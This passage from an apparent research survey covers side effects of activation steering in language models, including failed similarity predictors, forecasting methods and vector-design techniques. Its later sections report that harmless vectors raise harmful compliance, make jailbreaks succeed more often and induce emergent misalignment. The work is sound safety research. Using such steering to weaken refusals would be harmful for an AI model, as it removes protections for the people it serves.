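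Ordinary prompts can cause similar side effects. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to respond in each of 12 styles, such as "friendly" or "concise". A judge model compared each response with one written without a style instruction. The judge rated the concise response more expert in 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in 23.2%, where 50% would mean no difference. The styles also formed groups according to whether they made responses longer or shorter.

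Restoring the lost quality tended to undo the intended change. When Cho and colleagues told Llama 3 to be concise and added a steering vector for expertise, the share of responses that seemed more expert than the neutral ones rose from 28% to 66%, but the share that seemed more concise fell from 81% to 37%. Asking for both in the prompt gave 71% for expertise and 48% for conciseness. Some of these trade-offs may be unavoidable, since a short answer leaves less room to show expertise.

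### Why similar directions need not have similar effects

Steering behaviour A often affects behaviour B differently from how steering B affects A. A developer might try to predict these side effects by comparing the two steering vectors, usually by their cosine similarity, and expect steering A to strengthen B if the vectors point in similar directions. But the similarity is the same whichever behaviour the developer steers, so it can't predict the difference.

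On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where both effects were significant, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Further tests confirmed nearly all of these cases on the Gemma models and 46 of the 53 on Qwen.

This can happen because writing a feature is different from detecting it, as discussed earlier. Suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Suppose also that later layers express A in proportion to the activation's dot product with (1, −1), and B in proportion to its dot product with (0.5, 0.5).

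| Vector added | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B: (0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.7 |

Each vector strengthens its own behaviour, but A's vector also strengthens B, while B's vector weakens A. A cosine of 0.6 predicts that each will strengthen the other, which is wrong for B's effect on A. Any other similarity measure would also get one of the two effects wrong, because the effects have opposite signs and the similarity of A to B is equal to the similarity of B to A.

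This doesn't fully explain why cosine similarity performed so badly. If 26% of the pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure could still be right about half of the effects in those pairs and all of the others, or 87% in total. At 18%, the limit is 91%. The actual measures did much worse at predicting effects for behaviours left out of the fit:

| Variance in side effects explained | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
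|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Best variant for each model | 22% | 23% | 19% |

The best variant was whitened cosine for the Gemma models and plain cosine for Qwen. Whitened cosine gives less weight to directions along which ordinary activations vary a lot. Because the best variant differed between models, a developer would need to measure the side effects first to know which one to use. Cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which some researchers use as a safety check, also failed to predict changes in refusal.

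Making the vectors perpendicular does not solve the problem either. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, built steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits and then adjusted them so that every pair had a cosine of zero. They measured the difference in each trait between steering up and steering down, on a scale from 1 to 5. These are some of their results for Llama-3-8B:

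| Steered trait | Original vectors: steered trait | Original vectors: most affected other trait | Perpendicular vectors: steered trait | Perpendicular vectors: most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |

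The largest side effect remained about as large as the intended effect, and the model's text became less fluent. The example with A and B shows why a large side effect can remain. Replacing B's vector with (0, 1) makes it perpendicular to A's, but changes its effect on A from −0.2 to −1. B's effect on A depends on how B's vector lines up with the direction that later layers use for A, which the cosine between the two steering vectors does not measure.

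### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It has four steps:

1. They collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses from the unsteered model. For each response, they record activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five layers later, along with the judge's scores.
2. For each behaviour j, they train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the later activation.
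3. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large entries so that W doesn't fit accidental patterns in so few examples.
4. For a steering vector vᵢ, they calculate W vᵢ, the expected change at the later layer, and take its dot product with the probe.

The forecast for the effect of steering i on behaviour j is therefore

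M̂ᵢⱼ = ⟨W vᵢ, rⱼ⟩

Steering is expected to strengthen behaviour j if the value is positive and weaken it if the value is negative. For example, suppose W turns (x, y) into (0.5x, y − x), the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe is (0.4, 0.6). The expected change at the later layer is (0.5, −1), and its dot product with the probe is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. Taking the dot product of the steering vector itself with the probe would give 0.4, which has the wrong sign. The forecast from j to i uses a different steering vector and probe, so it can have the opposite sign to the forecast from i to j.

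This resembles Duan's approximation, with W and the probe together replacing the gradient. The gradient changes with the prompt but W does not, so the forecast can describe only an average effect. W also reflects how activations at the two layers vary together in ordinary text, which may differ from how the later activations change when someone alters the earlier ones.

To test the forecast, Ong and colleagues left out one steered behaviour at a time and predicted its effects on the 37–46 behaviours that their probes could recognise reliably. These are the average rank correlations between predicted and measured effects:

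| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe with the true activation change | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar measured behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

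The forecast did better than the other methods that need no steering, but fell far short of the limit. With all 67 behaviours included, its correlations fell to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. Most of the error seems to come from the probes, because replacing W vᵢ with the true change in the activations clearly helped only on Gemma-3-12B. Refitting the probes to measured side effects raised the correlations to 0.65–0.70, but this requires steering the model many times.

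Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50–58% of cases. Cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% right among the 10% it predicted to be largest, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The forecast's main practical advantage is that it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, whereas cosine similarity needs a working steering vector, which the researchers could not build for 15–20 of the 67 behaviours.

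The forecast was even more accurate on effects that were actually large, getting the sign right for 90–97% of those in its top tenth. But that tenth contained only about a fifth of all the large effects, so a developer who checked nothing else would miss most of them.

### Predicting how large a side effect will be

The forecast was worse at predicting the size of effects than a simple average for each affected behaviour. Of the five behaviours that the averages predicted a new steering vector would change most, 42–54% were among the largest tenth of measured effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecast.

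The averages work well because some behaviours change a lot whichever vector the researchers use. The affected behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in effect size, compared with 5–15% for the steered behaviour alone. Six of the nine strongest effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma-3-4B, for instance, were on initiative or giving examples.

A developer can calculate these averages only after steering the model with many other vectors and measuring the results. On a new model, the forecast takes much less work because it needs at most about 2,000 unsteered responses. For a model already in use, a developer could use the averages to choose which behaviours to check and the forecast to predict the direction of each change.

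The length of W vᵢ also roughly predicts a vector's total side effects. Its rank correlation with the measured total was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. Part of the correlation comes from differences in steering strength. Controlling for strength lowered the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer statistically significant.

### Reliance on the judge model

One judge model, Gemma-4-31B, produced all the scores in the three matrices. A second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored a sample from Gemma-3-4B, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.93. The results therefore probably don't depend on one judge's quirks, but two language models could make the same mistakes.

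The comparison with human judgement was less reassuring. One author rated 20 responses for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the team's standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, using analogies and keeping explanations simple for beginners. Initiative and giving examples, which account for many of the strongest effects, were not among the four. Twenty responses are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but it is still uncertain whether people would see these changes as the judge does.

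A Gemma judge might also favour text from Gemma models. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges tended to score models from their own family higher, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a later study that also found this preference in judges scoring text against a rubric. Such a preference would affect the slopes only if it varied with steering strength. Side effects were also at least as common on Qwen as on the Gemma models.

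A halo effect would be more serious, because if a response that scores well on one behaviour also gets undeserved credit on others, the matrix will contain side effects that don't exist. Ong and colleagues had the judge score each behaviour separately, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also does to limit halo effects. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the strength of the halo varied widely between judge models grading essays, but in a matched comparison, no model showed a stronger halo than the more susceptible of two human raters.

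The scores for unsteered text are the best evidence against a strong halo effect in this study. If the judge tended to raise or lower many scores together, one pattern should dominate those scores too, but the largest pattern explained only 9–10% of their variance, compared with about 64% of the variance in steering effects.

### Other models and combinations of vectors

The three models have between 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and two of them, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, belong to the same family. Side effects were more common on the larger Gemma model, and differences in measurement precision don't explain the gap. But two models are too few to show whether side effects increase with size, and nobody has repeated the measurement on a much larger model.

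Some results, including the share of variance explained by elaboration and terseness, were similar on all three models, but the behaviours with the most side effects differed. Safety behaviours such as detecting harmful intent had little to do with elaboration on the Gemma models, while on Qwen the elaboration and terseness pattern accounted for more than half of the effects on these behaviours.

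Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found even larger differences when they tried to steer 53 traits in two other models. They could strengthen 16 of 19 general traits (such as humour, sarcasm and neuroticism) in Qwen3-8B, but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. Some traits were already so strong in the unsteered model that steering could barely increase them. Such a trait would show few side effects when steered upward, but might still be easy to weaken.

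Ong and colleagues also added only one vector at a time, while a developer might want to change several behaviours at once. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once in Qwen3-8B, two traits that steering could strengthen separately sometimes both became much weaker than when each was steered alone. At the high strengths in that experiment, a developer could not always predict the effect of adding both vectors by summing their rows of the matrix, as they could if effects were perfectly linear.

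## Choosing features and directions with fewer off-target effects

Arad and colleagues' output score helps to find features that promote the right tokens, but it doesn't measure what else those features change. Other methods account for side effects when choosing a feature or building a steering vector. They often improve the balance between the intended effect and text quality, but their tests covered few of the behaviours that steering might disturb.

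### Building a vector from measured effects

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured how steering changes the text a model writes. They added a vector to the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 and had the steered model write 896 short texts. They then ran these texts back through the model and an SAE with 16,384 features. The effect of the vector is the change in each feature's average strength:

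y = average of f(h) on steered text − average of f(h) on unsteered text

The effects of steering with a feature sometimes differed greatly from the feature's label. In one hand-picked example, a feature fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years.

Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), uses such measurements to build new vectors. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map:

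ŷ = vM + b

Here v is the steering vector, scaled to length one. The column Mⱼ is the direction that raises feature j most, and b contains the changes that occur whichever vector they add. To target feature j, they use

s = Mⱼ / ‖Mⱼ‖ − λ Mb / ‖Mb‖

with λ = 1, and scale the result to length one. The first term strengthens the target feature, and the second counteracts the changes that steering tends to cause in general.

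This formula doesn't require the other features to stay the same. An alternative is to use the pseudoinverse of M to solve for a vector that raises feature j and changes no other feature. Suppose M₁ = (1, 0) and M₂ = (0.8, 0.6). Adding (1, 0) raises feature 1 by 1 and feature 2 by 0.8. Adding (0.6, −0.8) leaves feature 2 unchanged but raises feature 1 by only 0.6, which reduces the intended effect by 40%. With 16,384 features and only 2,304 dimensions, a vector generally can't leave all the other features unchanged, so the pseudoinverse gives only an approximate solution. In practice, this method did much worse than SAE-TS, with an average score of 0.12 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

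Chalnev and colleagues think SAE-TS still avoids some side effects because of how they chose the strength of the 50,000 training vectors. They set each vector's strength so that the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 0.5. Suppose two directions both raise the target feature by 0.01 per unit of strength. One disturbs many other features and reaches that increase in loss at a strength of 50, while the other reaches it at 100. The first then appears to raise the target by 0.5 and the second by 1, so the fitted map favours the second.

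They compared the methods on nine topics, with texts that began "I think". GPT-4o-mini rated how well each text fit the topic and how coherent it was, and the score is the product of the two average ratings. These are results for Gemma-2-2B at the best strength for each method:

| Topic | Difference of means | SAE feature | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
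| Praise | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Conspiracy | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Christianity | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

On Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.25, 0.22 and 0.34, and difference-of-means vectors beat SAE-TS on four of the nine topics.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer side effects. The plain London feature failed to make the model mention London even at high strengths, so most of the gain on that topic came from getting the model to mention London at all. Coherence was the only check for side effects, so a vector that made the model less accurate or more biased could still have scored well. The texts were only 32 tokens long and came from models without instruction training.

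Even the coherence ratings may be misleading. Moderate steering with SAE-TS raised coherence from 0.64 to about 0.71, which is odd because steering disturbs the model. The second term of the formula seems to make the model write more proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that this may have raised the judge's ratings.

### Predicting which features will steer cleanly

Measuring a vector's effects on text requires hundreds of generated texts for each vector. Duan tested whether cheaper statistics, computed before any steering, could identify features with fewer side effects. The experiment added a feature's decoder direction at the last token of a passage from Wikipedia, with a steering coefficient of 1, and recorded the change in the logits. If Δᵢ is the change in context i and Δ̄ is the average change, then

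stability = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

A feature has a stability of 1 if all its effects lie along one line, even if they have opposite signs. For example, the changes (3, 0) and (−1, 0) average to (1, 0), so stability is 1 although the effect is reversed in the second context. A signed version of the measure omits the absolute value.

The second measure covers changes in other features. Duan used a fixed panel of frequently active SAE features at a later layer and counted how many changed by more than 0.05:

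collateral = average number of changed features / average length of Δᵢ

If 12 features change and the logit change has a length of 4, collateral is 12/4 = 3. Dividing by the length of the logit change prevents a feature from getting a low score just because it has little effect. But the measure doesn't distinguish intended from unintended logit changes. If the same 12 features changed and the logit change had a length of 8, collateral would fall to 1.5, even if all the extra change was unwanted.

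One of the statistics, decoder crowding, measures how close a feature's decoder direction d is to its K nearest neighbours:

crowding = (1/K) Σₖ |cos(d, dₖ)|

With three neighbours at cosines of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, crowding is 0.4. A push along a crowded direction would probably disturb more features. Other statistics include the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, how many features tend to fire with this one, and the "direct-logit footprint", the change in logits that the decoder direction would cause if the later layers were skipped.

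Duan measured 300 features in each of four models and fitted a ridge regression to predict side effects from these statistics. On features left out of the fit, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of changed features was 0.56 for GPT-2-small, 0.61 for Pythia-70M, 0.38 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B.

For a more practical test, Duan ranked held-out features by predicted cleanliness, which combined both measures. Duan then compared 25–32 features from the top of the ranking with the same number from the bottom, on passages not used in the earlier measurements. High stability and low collateral are better.

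| Model | Stability: top | Stability: bottom | Collateral: top | Collateral: bottom | Significant improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 | Collateral |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 | Collateral |

The improvement on Llama is the clearest for collateral, at about 26%. Multiplying collateral by the average length of the logit change gives roughly 2.7 changed features instead of 3.6, out of a panel of 1,024. When Duan repeated the test with Llama SAEs four times as wide, the statistics still predicted side effects fairly well, but the difference in collateral (0.248 against 0.293) was no longer significant.

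On Gemma, the ranking hardly beat picking features at random: the top group had a collateral of 0.433, and random features had 0.434. On GPT-2, the top group was significantly more stable than random features but did not have significantly lower collateral. Its collateral was significantly lower than the bottom group's, but this difference lost significance under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests, and also when Duan doubled the steering strength.

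### Why the best predictor changed between models

The best predictor varied across models. Crowding best predicted the number of changed features in GPT-2 (correlation 0.47), and the direct-logit footprint best predicted it in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). In Gemma, the strongest predictor was the length of the encoder direction, which had a correlation of 0.35 with signed stability.

Differences between the SAEs explain part of this. Within each of the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma SAEs, all decoder directions have the same length, so length can't predict anything. Llama's decoder directions vary in length, so a coefficient of 1 pushes the activation further for some features than for others, and decoder length had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the logit change. Average crowding also differs, from 0.39 in GPT-2's SAE to 0.18 in Gemma's.

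The depth of the steered layer probably matters too. Pythia-70M has only one layer after the steered layer, so much of the effect should reach the logits directly, which would make the direct-logit footprint a good predictor. Gemma has about 13 layers remaining and Llama has 15. Having fewer layers left may also explain why stability is far higher in Pythia than in the two larger models, where even the top features' effects pointed in quite different directions from one context to the next. But the four settings differ in model and SAE design as well as layer. Duan regards the SAE differences as context for the results, not as a test of what caused them.

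These measurements also cover only very weak steering. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Chalnev and colleagues found that their London vector worked best at a strength of 100, and they added it at every token. Steering that strongly can push many more features past their thresholds. Duan did not have the steered models write text, so the measurements could have missed changes in accuracy, tone or refusal. They could also have missed changes in rare features outside the panel.

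### Limiting how the activation changes

Instead of looking for a better feature, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the steering direction d and look for a less harmful way to move the activation towards it. Their method, COAST, scales the activation h and the direction d to length one, then looks for a new activation x that solves

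minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d · x = α

Here α is the desired cosine between the new activation and the steering direction, not a steering coefficient. After finding x, COAST restores the activation's original length to avoid disrupting the model's internal scaling. The matrix Σ determines how heavily COAST penalizes a change in each direction. Ideally Σ would reflect every feature the developer wants to preserve, but nobody can list them all, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate it as the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. With this estimate, COAST penalizes changes more heavily along directions where ordinary activations are large.

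Suppose h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), d = (1, 0, 0) and the target cosine with d is α = 0.6. Suppose also that a change along the second axis is penalized ten times as much as an equal change along either other axis. Rotating h straight towards d gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64), with a penalty of 0.53. The activation (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) also has length one and the target cosine, but its penalty is only 0.43 because it leaves the second coordinate unchanged. The straight rotation is an existing method called Slerp, and it is the best solution when changes in all directions are penalized equally.

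Nguyen and colleagues steered one behaviour, refusal, in four models. At the same rate of steering success, COAST kept accuracy on general benchmarks up to 20% higher than plain vector addition did. But it barely differed from Slerp. These are averages over a range of steering strengths:

| Model | Steering success: Slerp | Steering success: COAST | Accuracy: Slerp | Accuracy: COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
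| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Most of the advantage over vector addition must therefore come from what COAST and Slerp share, not from the cost matrix. Both preserve the activation's length. In these tests, both also multiplied α by the absolute value of the activation's original cosine with d, so they changed unrelated tokens very little, while vector addition shifted every token equally. Because α lies between −1 and 1, this rule can weaken or reverse the activation's alignment with d but never strengthen it, so the tests don't show how well COAST would amplify a feature. COAST also took only one optimisation step from the Slerp solution, which left it little room to improve.

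As evidence for their cost measure, Nguyen and colleagues report that its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. They tested one model, varying the strength of COAST and vector addition. Stronger steering raises the cost and lowers accuracy, so a strong negative correlation is unsurprising. It doesn't show that the measure can identify the less harmful of two equally strong interventions.

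The benchmarks had 100 questions each and covered subjects such as science, common sense and mathematics. These scores and perplexity would reveal a broad loss of ability but not a change in bias or tone. The cost matrix may also penalise changes to a safety-relevant direction only lightly if that direction rarely appears in web text. Developers could give such directions extra weight, but the experiments did not test this. Developers who know which behaviour they want to protect can also remove the part of the vector that harms it, as others have done for refusal.

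### Matching the features of example text

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, starts from examples of the text that the model should write. For each SAE feature, let pᵢ be the share of target examples on which it fires and rᵢ the share for the text before steering. Morise measures the difference between them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

jᵢ = H((pᵢ + rᵢ)/2) − ½H(pᵢ) − ½H(rᵢ)

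where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If the feature fires on 90% of the target examples and 10% of the other text, the divergence is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. If the two rates are equal, it is 0. The method, DESSIRT, looks for a steering vector that reduces the total divergence over all features.

To avoid generating text for every possible vector, DESSIRT approximates the change in this total as

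J(z) = t · z + ½ zᵀQz

where z contains the amount of each feature's decoder direction in the vector. The SAE's weights and the firing rates determine t and Q. DESSIRT adds one feature at a time. If a candidate has slope e and curvature q after accounting for the features already chosen, the best amount to add is −e/q, which lowers the divergence by e²/2q. With e = −2 and q = 4, for instance, the best amount is 0.5 and the divergence falls by 0.5.

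A second function of the same form estimates how far the vector would move the model away from general text. DESSIRT skips any candidate whose estimated shift exceeds a fixed limit. The limit applies to each new feature separately, not to the finished vector, so the shifts from several acceptable features can still add up.

Morise tested the method by having models write a question about a debate topic and steering them towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about evidence or alternatives. A judge model decided which kind each question was. The comparison method, SDCV, selects features by how much their activations differ between the target examples and the rest. Averaged over the seven kinds, these are the shares of questions of the intended kind for Gemma-2-9B, at the best settings that kept the writing fluent:

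| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| DESSIRT | 87% | 95% |
| SDCV | 86% | 88% |

Prompting produced the intended kind 82% of the time. DESSIRT's lead at layer 20 was negligible. About three quarters of its lead at layer 31 came from questions about scope, where it scored 93% and SDCV scored 60%. Morise reports the best result from several settings, and DESSIRT also had the budget to adjust, which may have helped it slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, DESSIRT reached a higher peak than SDCV for six of the seven kinds.

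The only check for side effects was a score for fluency and for whether the output was a proper question. The budget added little protection because the "general text" in this experiment was the same seven sets of questions. Nothing in the objective would have prevented the vector from harming arithmetic or factual recall, and no benchmark tested for such harm.

In a second experiment, Morise used a simpler version, based only on the slope t, to make Llama's answers to jailbreak prompts safer. Of the ten most influential features it selected, four fired on text related to safety or refusal. The other six fired on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", so a developer searching by label would probably have missed them. Strengthening such features might also change the tone of harmless conversations, but the experiment measured only safety and fluency.

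## Steering for harmless goals and the loss of refusal

Several groups have found that steering vectors with no harmful purpose often weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They mainly measured the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The usual checks for side effects, accuracy and fluency scores, don't measure this.

### Random directions and harmless features

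Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested random directions and the decoder directions of SAE features, neither of which was designed to weaken refusal. They added one vector at a time, at every token, while models answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They tested the random directions on models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, and the SAE features on Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model judged the answers and counted incoherent ones as safe.

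In the version published at ICLR 2026, *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in random directions raised the harmful compliance rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The 2025 preprint gave a range of 2–27%. The preprint also reported that SAE features raised the rate by 2–4 percentage points more than random directions did, while the conference version reports comparable effects. There is therefore little reason to think that interpretable features are more dangerous than random directions, but they don't seem to be safer either.

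The preprint gives more detail, though its rates may be too high. Averaged over all requests and random directions, Llama-3-8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 10%. Llama's rate ranged from 6% for requests for expert advice to 27% for requests about malware and hacking. The SAE features that most often made a model comply represented harmless concepts, and a feature that made it comply with one request often didn't with others. A developer therefore couldn't solve the problem by avoiding a short list of features.

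These steering vectors were very large, between 0.75 and 2 times as long as an average activation. At the top of that range, normalisation alone shrinks the rest of the activation by about 55%, so some of the lost refusal may come from weakening the original signal, regardless of the steering direction. This would also help explain why Ong and colleagues, who mostly used much weaker steering, found that random directions had almost no effect.

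The average increase in compliance doesn't show that most random directions weaken refusal. The unsteered models complied with none of the requests, so a direction that strengthened refusal could not lower the compliance rate. Even if half the directions strengthened refusal and half weakened it, the average would still go up.

### Vectors built from harmless data

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied two vectors that a developer might want to use, unlike a random direction. The first is meant to make the model refuse fewer harmless requests. To get it, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful answer, and found the direction that separated the two. The second makes the model answer in JSON, a structured data format. It is the difference between the model's mean activations on 400 prompts with and without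 an instruction to use JSON.

They added the JSON vector with a strength that depends on the activation:

h′ = h + (z − h · u) u

Here u is the vector scaled to length one, and z is the average of h · u on prompts that ask for JSON. This sets the activation's component along u to z at every token, much as clamping sets a feature to a fixed value.

Both vectors did what the researchers wanted on all three models they tested:

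| Model | Harmless requests refused: no steering | Harmless requests refused: compliance vector | Valid JSON: no steering | Valid JSON: JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9% | 6% | 61% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 0% | 63% | 69% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 1% | 69% | 81% |

Both vectors also raised the harmful compliance rate on every model, measured on 400 harmful requests that contained no attempt to trick the model. The compliance vector raised it from 2% to 38.5% on Llama-3-8B, while preventing only two refusals per 100 harmless requests. The JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama-2-7B.

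The JSON result is more surprising, because the format of an answer has no obvious connection to whether the model should give it. Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector to suppress refusals, so it isn't strange that it suppressed some the model should have kept. The conference version of *Steering Externalities* adds that vectors for truthfulness and reasoning can also weaken refusal.

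Steering also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. Against one automated jailbreak method, Llama-2-7B complied with 77% of harmful requests without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The attacker had no access to the vector and could only send prompts and read the replies. The increases were smaller for two other methods. One of these succeeded on 10% of requests without steering and 14% with the JSON vector, a difference of only two requests out of 50.

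### The first few tokens

Xiong and colleagues think that steering does most of its damage at the very start of a reply. They split the probability of a reply y to a request x into two factors:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

Earlier work suggests that safety training mainly affects the first factor. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, while one that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket usually goes on to answer. Steering towards JSON makes the bracket more likely, which leaves less probability for the apology.

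A small change in how a model begins its replies can greatly increase harmful compliance. Suppose a model begins 98% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and ends up complying 1% of the time after a refusal and 90% of the time after any other opening. Its harmful compliance rate is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90, or about 3%. If steering reduces the share of replies that begin with a refusal to 70% and changes nothing else, the rate rises to about 28%.

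To test the idea, they took 125 harmful replies written by another model and measured how much steering changed the next-token probabilities at each position. The change was largest at the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then quickly levelled off. This fits the explanation, but the steered and unsteered models were both given the same harmful reply. After a few words, both would assign high probability to its continuation, so the gap might shrink even if steering also affected later decisions. A more direct test would be to give the steered model the first words of a refusal and count how often it complied anyway.

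The researchers also found that a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts by the model's activations at every layer. If the classifier scores an activation h as w · h, adding a vector αv to h changes the score by α(w · v), which can be enough to make the classifier label a harmful prompt as harmless. At one late layer, the compliance vector had this effect on 60.8% of harmful prompts and the JSON vector on 58.2%.

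These percentages are weak evidence, because Xiong and colleagues drew the boundary on a two-dimensional map of the activations, made with a method that distorts distances. The two percentages are also nearly equal, even though the compliance vector increased harmful answers the most, so crossing the boundary can't be all that matters.

### An audit of six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that harmless-looking vectors can also strengthen refusal. They tested Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed difference-of-means vectors from multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, openness and a model's awareness of what it is, and applied them with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5.

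On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the harmful compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under two simple jailbreaks, some vectors changed it by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

A trait's name was a poor guide to whether steering towards it would make the models comply more or less. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made them comply more, as one might expect of a model more eager to please. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems, which has no clear connection to refusal, made them comply less. So did steering towards opposing LGBTQ rights. That vector also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer. A vector that seems to improve safety may therefore just make the model refuse more requests of all kinds, as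 amplifying a refusal feature did in Phi-3 Mini.

Without steering, the larger Qwen models complied less than the smaller ones, but steering changed their behavior more. This could matter for commercial models, which are often much larger than 32 billion parameters, but four models from one family are too few to predict how steering would affect them.

### How far a vector from insecure code spread

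The vectors in these studies came from harmless data or from questions about a model's traits. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) started with unsafe data on one narrow topic and measured how widely its effect spread. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector could do the same without changing the model's weights.

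Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on programming requests with insecure answers. They ran 6,000 of the requests, without the answers, through both the original and the fine-tuned model. For each layer, they used the average difference between the two models' activations as a steering vector, which they added to the original model.

They tested the steered model on harmful requests in 16 categories, such as disinformation, malware and financial advice, and counted only answers that were harmful and coherent. The unsteered model gave almost no such answers. Steering raised the share in all 16 categories. On both benchmarks, the steered model gave more such answers overall than the fine-tuned model the vector came from. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects. At high steering strengths, the share fell because the text became incoherent.

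A single general loss of refusal could explain the spread across categories, since all 16 contain requests that the model would normally refuse. Harmful answers to innocent questions would be a broader finding, and harder to explain by weaker refusal alone. A comparison with a random vector of the same length would also help, because Korznikov and colleagues found that strong random steering can weaken refusal by itself.

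### Overlap with the refusal direction

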